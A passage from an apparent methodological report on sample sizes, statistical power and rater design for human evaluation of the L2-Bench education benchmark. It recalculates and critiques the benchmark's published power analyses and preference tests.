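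Eighteen test developers and 18 teachers would each rate 12 items, four in each version, and nobody would see two versions of the same item. Each version of an item would get three ratings from each group. At ten minutes per item, the ratings would take 72 hours in total, half of them from test developers (own calculations). Raters would first say whether an item has a serious fault and, if so, describe the fault. Somebody who doesn't know the rater's profession would check whether the description matches the planted fault.

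The unchanged versions are needed to separate skill from severity. A rater who rejects everything finds every fault. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice things, offers a measure that takes false alarms into account:

d′ = z(share of faulty items flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the rater can't tell faulty items from sound ones. The table gives two possible results for the technical faults, calculated for this report from invented figures.

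| | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test developers | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Teachers, if they are only more lenient | 50% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Teachers, if they miss technical faults | 35% | 20% | 0.5 |

In the second row, teachers flag fewer faulty items than test developers do but are almost as good at distinguishing faulty items from sound ones. Asking teachers to be stricter might be enough, and reserving assessment items for test developers would gain little. In the third row, teachers are worse at making this distinction, so specialists need to review the items.

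The results would also tell a team how to make up a panel of three. Suppose that test developers find 70% of technical faults and 30% of practical ones, while teachers find 35% and 60%. If each rater finds faults independently, the chance that at least one of the three finds a given fault is as follows (own calculations):

| Panel | Technical fault | Practical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Three test developers | 97% | 66% |
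| Two test developers, one teacher | 94% | 80% |
| One test developer, two teachers | 87% | 89% |
| Three teachers | 73% | 94% |

If a teacher replaced one test developer, the panel would catch three percentage points fewer technical faults and about 15 points more practical ones. The advantage of a mixed panel is probably larger than this, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things, which makes three test developers less useful together than calculated. Acting on a single rater's objection, however, produces many false alarms that somebody has to review. If each rater flags 20% of sound items, at least one of three will object to 49% of them (own calculation).

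An experiment of this size would estimate the difference between the groups' detection rates to within about 20 percentage points (own calculation). It could reliably reveal a difference between 70% and 35%, but not one between 70% and 60%. The smaller difference would hardly justify reserving items.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and raters who know that some items are faulty will look harder. Both groups face these problems, so the comparison between them is affected less than the detection rates are. A team can make the faults more natural by taking them from its own drafts. L2-Bench's experts corrected items that a language model had drafted, and undoing one correction would restore a fault the model made. But the experts had already noticed these faults, so the experiment could not show which group is better at finding faults the experts missed.

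## How many raters and ratings are needed to detect a small difference?

Small differences take far more data to detect than large ones, so before recruiting anyone, a team should work out the smallest difference its panel could detect.

The significance level is the probability of reporting a difference when none exists, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. The usual target is 80%, which means a study that just meets it will miss a difference of that size one time in five. The smallest detectable difference is the smallest one for which a study reaches the target power.

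### Sample sizes for blind comparisons

If the practitioners in Stage B of L2-Bench had no preference between the reference answer and the model's, they would choose the reference answer about 50% of the time. In a sample of n choices, that share would vary with a standard error of 0.5/√n. In a two-sided test, which can detect a preference in either direction, a result is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

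Now suppose that the true share preferring the reference answer is p. Results then vary around p, and 80% of them are above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the threshold for significance:

0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n = p − 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The table applies this to several values of p, assuming that every choice is independent (own calculations).

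| True share preferring the reference answer | Comparisons needed | Rater time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 4 hours |
| 65% | 85 | 7 hours |
| 60% | 194 | 16 hours |
| 55% | 783 | 65 hours |
| 53% | about 2,180 | 182 hours |
| 52% | about 4,900 | 408 hours |

Halving a rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of observations needed to detect the difference. Higher power also requires more observations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own medical answers, calculated that it needed about 114 observations to distinguish 65% from 50% with 90% power, compared with 85 for 80% power.

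*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a simpler formula. For 90% power, a study needs about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is the distance from 50% of the share favouring one model. Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In one example, 56% of 50 pilot judgments favour one model, so δ is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 judgments.

But 50 judgments are too few for this purpose. The 95% confidence interval around 56% runs from 42% to 70%, so the full study might need only 66 judgments, or there might be no preference to detect (own calculation). It seems better to start from the smallest preference that would matter. If practitioners chose the reference answers only 52% of the time, the experts' revisions would have achieved very little, and few teams would need to spend 408 hours on rating to establish that.

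### What the L2-Bench comparison could detect

Edgell and colleagues expected practitioners to prefer the reference answer about 70% of the time. They calculated that 38 items per competency would be enough to detect that preference with a one-tailed test, which checks for a preference in only one direction.

Practitioners chose the reference answer in 51.3% of 1,402 comparisons. (The figures for the twelve competencies add up to 725 choices, or 51.7%, a difference too small to affect the conclusions.) With this many comparisons, the team could reliably detect a true share of about 53.7% or more overall. Within a single competency, which had between 100 and 142 comparisons, it could detect only a share of about 63% or more (own calculations).

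The study was therefore easily large enough to test the team's expectation, which was wrong. The 95% interval for the overall share is about 49% to 54%, and the intervals for eleven of the twelve competencies also exclude 70% (own calculations).

Edgell and colleagues go further and suggest that practitioners cannot distinguish the model's answers from the reference answers in those eleven competencies. They acknowledge the lack of a "no preference" option, but a larger problem is that a non-significant result is weak evidence that two things are equal. In activity planning, practitioners chose the reference answer in 44.6% of 112 comparisons, with an interval from 35% to 54% (own calculation). That interval is compatible with a clear preference for the model's answers or a slight one for the reference answers.

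To show equivalence, a team has to decide in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method with equivalence bounds of this kind. In the usual test, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference has to fall within the bounds.

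For L2-Bench, that interval is about 49.1% to 53.5%, which falls within bounds of 45% and 55% but not 47% and 53%. This is fairly good evidence of a nearly even split overall, although the team had not set any bounds. No single competency's interval could fit within even the wider bounds, because each extends at least 6.9 points either side of its estimate. If preferences are even, a team needs about 860 comparisons for 80% power with bounds five points either side of 50%, and about 5,400 with bounds two points either side (own calculations).

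Practitioners could also split evenly overall even if they can tell the answers apart, for example by agreeing that the reference answer is much better for half the items and much worse for the rest. The team could check this in its existing data by measuring how often two practitioners agree on items that several people compared. They would agree about half the time if they couldn't tell the answers apart, so much higher agreement would mean that the answers differ in ways they recognise.

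Letting raters say "no preference" would also have reduced the number of comparisons needed. Suppose 60% of raters have no preference and pick at random when forced to choose, while 60% of the others prefer the reference answer. The reference answer's overall share is then only 54%, which takes about 1,220 comparisons to detect. With a "no preference" option, the team could analyse only the decisive choices and would need 194 of them, or about 485 comparisons in all (own calculations). Lee also discards ties and describes the result as a best case, because ties carry no information about which answer is better.

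Across twelve tests, the only competency with a significant result was managing social and emotional aspects, where practitioners chose the reference answer in 64 of 100 comparisons. The results paper gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.004, but an exact test gives about 0.007 (own calculation).

The difference between the published and recalculated p-values matters because the team ran twelve tests. Even if practitioners had no preference in any competency, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be about 46% (own calculation). The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving a threshold of 0.0042. The published p-value is just below this threshold, but the recalculated one is above it. Holm's method, which the software library *evalci* (2026) can apply to every comparison between models, uses the same threshold for the smallest p-value,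 so the recalculated result would not be significant under that method either.

The twelve shares vary about as much as expected if the true preference were the same in all twelve (p = 0.37, own calculation). It is plausible that human experts improve answers about anxious or discouraged learners more than they improve a quiz, but this study doesn't establish it. The 64% is probably an overestimate because it is the highest of twelve noisy figures, so a follow-up on this competency alone should plan for a smaller preference. If the true share is 60%, the follow-up would need 194 comparisons.

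### Several ratings from one person

All these calculations treat ratings as independent. But if a rater is lenient, all their ratings reflect that, so another rating from them adds less to an estimate of what practitioners think than a first rating from someone new.

The design effect measures how much this increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of ratings per person, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, in this case the share of the variance that comes from differences between raters. If the ICC is 0, several ratings from one person are as informative as the same number from different people. If it is 1, each person gives the same score every time, so all of their ratings together are only as informative as one.

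Each person in L2-Bench gave 6.5 ratings on average, and the ICC for authenticity is 0.265. This gives a design effect of about 2.5, so the 1,447 ratings contain about as much information as 590 independent ones. The margin of error on the average rating of 4.42 grows from 0.04 to about 0.06 (own calculations). The paper's misprinted figure of 3.1 ratings per practitioner would give a design effect of about 1.6.

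The average is so far above the target of 4.0 that the correction doesn't change the conclusion, but it weakened the apparent differences between groups of practitioners.

The formula also assumes everyone gives the same number of ratings, whereas L2-Bench raters could rate anywhere from a few items to 30. If 190 people had rated four items each and the other 31 about 22 each, the design effect would be about 4 and the margin of error about 0.08 (own calculation). Letting enthusiastic raters do extra items is an easy way to get more ratings, but it makes the average depend heavily on a few people.

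A team can avoid estimating the ICC by calculating clustered standard errors, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for benchmarks with related questions. The method starts from the ordinary variance of the average and adds a term for every pair of scores in the same cluster:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × sum of (score i − average) × (score j − average)

If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller's clusters are questions about the same text. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and one model's clustered standard error on it was three times the ordinary one. In a panel, each cluster would be the ratings given by one person.

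This kind of mistake seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small. The published standard error for L2-Bench's authenticity average is about 36% too small, because it ignores the dependence between a rater's scores (own calculation).

Blind comparisons can also be dependent, because a rater who likes long answers may choose the longer one every time, whichever source it comes from. Edgell and colleagues give no ICC for preferences. An ICC of 0.05 would raise the smallest preference share they could detect overall from 53.7% to 54.2%, and an ICC of 0.20 would raise it to 55.4% (own calculations).

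Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much ignoring this dependence understates the number of ratings needed. They simulated comparisons between two models by resampling real ratings, including ratings of how toxic social media comments were. In the toxicity dataset, the same people had rated every comment in a batch of 20. To detect the worse model by comparing majority votes, the researchers needed 500 ratings when they ignored the batches and 2,500 when they kept each batch's raters together.

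### The planned power of L2-Bench

The methods paper contains a list of power calculations, which is more than most benchmark teams publish. These are the main entries:

| Analysis | Difference or precision sought | Planned power or sample |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the reference answer | 70% against 50% | Well powered with 38 items per competency |
| Agreement between practitioners | Fleiss' kappa of 0.60 against 0.40 | Well powered with 103 items per competency |
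| Agreement with the LLM judge | Cohen's kappa of 0.60, within 0.15 | Well powered with 100 items |
| Failures that the LLM judge catches | 85%, within 8 points | Well powered with 150 items |
| Differences between competencies | d of 0.30 or more | About 45% power |
| Differences between practitioner groups | r of 0.30 | About 68–92% power |

The entry on failures is less certain than it looks, because its margin of error depends on the number of failures rather than the number of items. The team wanted the judge to catch at least 80% of the failures that practitioners identified. For the chosen judge, the appendix of the results paper gives a recall of 0.938, a precision of 0.935 and an accuracy of 90.2%. These figures are consistent only if about 77% of the criteria belong to the class being detected, so that class is almost certainly passes. If so, the judge caught about 78% of the failures,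 slightly below the target. That estimate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, because only about 75 of the 326 criteria were failures (own calculations).

**Comparing competencies.** In the fifth row, d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For authenticity ratings, a d of 0.30 is about 0.23 points on the five-point scale (own calculation). With 45% power, the team would miss a difference of this size more often than detect it, and Edgell and colleagues advise caution.

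The actual study had even less power than planned, because it sampled 42 items per competency instead of 108. If each item's average rating counts as one independent observation, detecting a d of 0.30 with 80% power takes about 175 items per competency. On that assumption, 108 items would give about 60% power and 42 would give only 28%. The plan's estimate for 108 items was lower, at 45%, perhaps because it allowed for raters who rate several items.

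The team also planned to compare all 66 pairs of competencies with a Bonferroni correction. This correction would reduce the power for any one pair to about 12% with 108 items and 2% with 42 (own calculations).

An r of 0.30 means that a random member of one group rates higher than a random member of the other 65% of the time. Among L2-Bench raters, this corresponds to a difference of about a quarter of a point between the groups' averages. The power range of 68–92% roughly fits the comparisons between recruitment channels. But the power to detect a difference of this size between the eight people with two to five years' experience and the 189 with more than ten was only about 30%. For a panel grouped by competency, the most important comparison is between assessment specialists and teachers. The original plan had 18 specialists and 60 teachers, which would have given that comparison about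 50% power (own calculations). Edgell and colleagues reasonably describe their group comparisons as exploratory.

### Why many small strata weaken comparisons

Dividing a fixed number of ratings among more strata makes each stratum's average less precise. With k equal strata, the smallest detectable difference between two of them grows in proportion to √k. The number of pairs to compare also grows, to k(k − 1)/2, so any correction for multiple tests becomes stricter.

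The table shows both effects for 1,447 authenticity ratings from 221 people, with 80% power. In the shared design, but not in the nested one, the same raters rate equal numbers of items in the two strata, so their severity cancels out. I calculated the differences from the published variances and give them in points on the five-point scale.

| Strata | Ratings in each | Pairs | Nested, one comparison | Nested, corrected for all pairs | Shared, one comparison |
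|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 724 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 241 | 15 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 121 | 66 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

With twelve nested strata, the team could reliably detect a difference between two competencies among all 66 pairwise comparisons only if it were at least about two-thirds of a point. That is larger than the 0.42-point gap between the overall average of 4.42 and the target of 4.0.

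A team doesn't have to make all these comparisons. If it mainly wants to know whether items on creating assessments are worse than the rest, it can test that alone and avoid the correction. It can also merge strata for the analysis, for example by treating the three planning competencies as one. The team should choose its comparisons before seeing the ratings, because the largest gap among twelve averages will often be large just by chance.

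Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that their fallback for low recruitment, which cuts the number of items, also costs power at the competency level.

### More raters, more items or more ratings per item

A team that can afford more ratings could recruit more people, add items, or have each item rated more often. Which is best depends on where the variation comes from. If R raters give N ratings on I items, and everybody has a similar workload, the variance of the overall average is roughly:

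V(rater)/R + V(item)/I + V(error)/N

For L2-Bench's authenticity ratings, V(rater) is 0.158. The remaining 0.436 comes from items and error in unknown proportions, so we assume that items account for 0.10. The table shows what doubling the number of ratings would achieve (own calculations).

| Design | Raters | Items | Ratings | Margin of error on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 221 | 474 | 1,447 | 0.067 |
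| Same people rate the same items more often | 221 | 474 | 2,894 | 0.063 |
| Same people rate twice as many items | 221 | 948 | 2,894 | 0.060 |
| Twice as many people rate the same items | 442 | 474 | 2,894 | 0.051 |
| Twice as many people and items | 442 | 948 | 2,894 | 0.047 |

Asking the same people for twice as much work reduces the margin much less than recruiting new people does.

More raters cannot fully make up for too few items, or vice versa. With unlimited raters but only 474 items, the margin could not fall below about 0.03, and with unlimited items but only 221 raters, it could not fall below about 0.05 (own calculations). Similarly, when a team compares two systems using few items, power levels off below 100% no matter how many people rate them, because the result still depends on which items the team happened to choose. This limit disappears if the team wants a conclusion only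 about those items.

On the L2-Bench leaderboard, each model answered every task three times, but 85–92% of the variance in its average score came from differences between tasks. Even collecting unlimited answers per task would therefore reduce the standard error by only 4–8% (own calculation).

More ratings per item are worthwhile when a team wants to judge individual items. With three ratings, an item's average has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, which is too large to distinguish a 3.5 from a 4. Reducing the margin to 0.5 points takes about eight ratings per item, so 1,447 ratings would cover only about 180 items (own calculations). Assigning raters in two phases, with extra ratings only for doubtful items, is probably more efficient.

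### Recent work on raters and items

Some recent studies put more emphasis on ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) fitted statistical models to real ratings and used them to simulate a panel and two AI models. The first AI model answered just as the panel would, and the second was slightly worse. The paper then measured how often a significance test detected the difference with different numbers of items and ratings. For many measures, five to ten ratings per item were not enough. With the total number of ratings fixed, using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could give more reproducible results.

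Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, present this line of research as a way to choose the best split. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, teams should use at least ten raters per item instead of the usual three to five, and about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the team divides them well.

Homan and colleagues treated ratings as anonymous, so their simulations did not account for one person rating many items. Pandita and colleagues accounted for this. The table gives some of their results for conversations that 123 people rated for safety, and for the toxicity ratings. "Majority vote" means only the most common rating of each item counts, while "distribution" means the model has to match the whole spread of ratings.

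| Ratings | What the measure compares | Total ratings needed | Ratings per item | Items (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Majority vote | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
| Safety | Distribution | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Toxicity | Majority vote | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity | Distribution | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

The best split between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depends on the data and the question. Measuring how opinion on an item divides requires many ratings of that item, but for a majority verdict on toxicity, one rating on each of 2,500 comments worked best.

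These results transfer only partly to expert panels. Ten conversations may be enough to show that one simulated model differs from another, but ten items could not even cover L2-Bench's twelve competencies. The simulated differences were also large, since the researchers had randomly altered 30% of the worse model's responses. Detecting a subtle difference would take many more ratings. Ten ratings per item would leave L2-Bench with about 145 items, or 12 per competency (own calculation), which seems too few to represent a field. More ratings per item are easier to justify for criteria on which experts disagree for good reasons, because three raters are too few to show whether opinion is divided evenly or one rater is unusual.

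### Having the same raters judge both systems

Careful pairing can save more ratings than any change in the number of raters or items. Two models that answer the same questions usually find the same ones hard. Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and then averaging these differences. The variance of the result is:

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)) / n

Cov(A, B) is the covariance, which is positive if the two models tend to do well on the same questions. Miller gives an example in which both scores have a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5. He says pairing reduces the variance of the difference by one third, but his formula gives one half. He calculates that detecting a difference of three percentage points with 80% power takes about 969 questions, and recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. With the corrected reduction, it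 takes about 727 questions (own calculations).

A paired comparison could settle an uncertain ranking in L2-Bench, where GPT 5.4 scored 84.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.4%. Their confidence intervals overlap (83.4–84.8% and 82.7–84.2%), although Edgell and colleagues say that the intervals of neighbouring models overlap only in the middle of the table. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the difference is 1.4 standard errors. If they have a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance, and a slightly higher correlation would make it significant (own calculations). Even then, the test would account only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, not for errors by the LLM judge.

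In a human panel, a team can pair raters as well as items. Suppose 100 people each give six ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, to answers from two systems, with the same variances as in the previous example (own calculations).

| Design | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| Different raters and different tasks for each system | 0.29 points |
| Same raters, different tasks | 0.18 points |
| Same raters, same tasks | 0.13 points |

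All three designs use 600 ratings. The second cancels out the raters' severity, and the third also cancels out the difficulty of the tasks. The team would need nearly five times as many ratings to detect a difference of 0.13 points with the first design.

Stage B of L2-Bench was already paired this way, so the team could not have gained much more from pairing. To detect a smaller preference, its main options were to recruit more raters and to add a "no preference" button.

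Pairing cancels out differences in raters' severity, but some raters may still consistently prefer one system's style. If this preference varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the smallest detectable difference in the third design rises from 0.13 to 0.16 points. With the same total of 600 ratings but only 20 raters giving 30 each, it rises to 0.23 points (own calculations).
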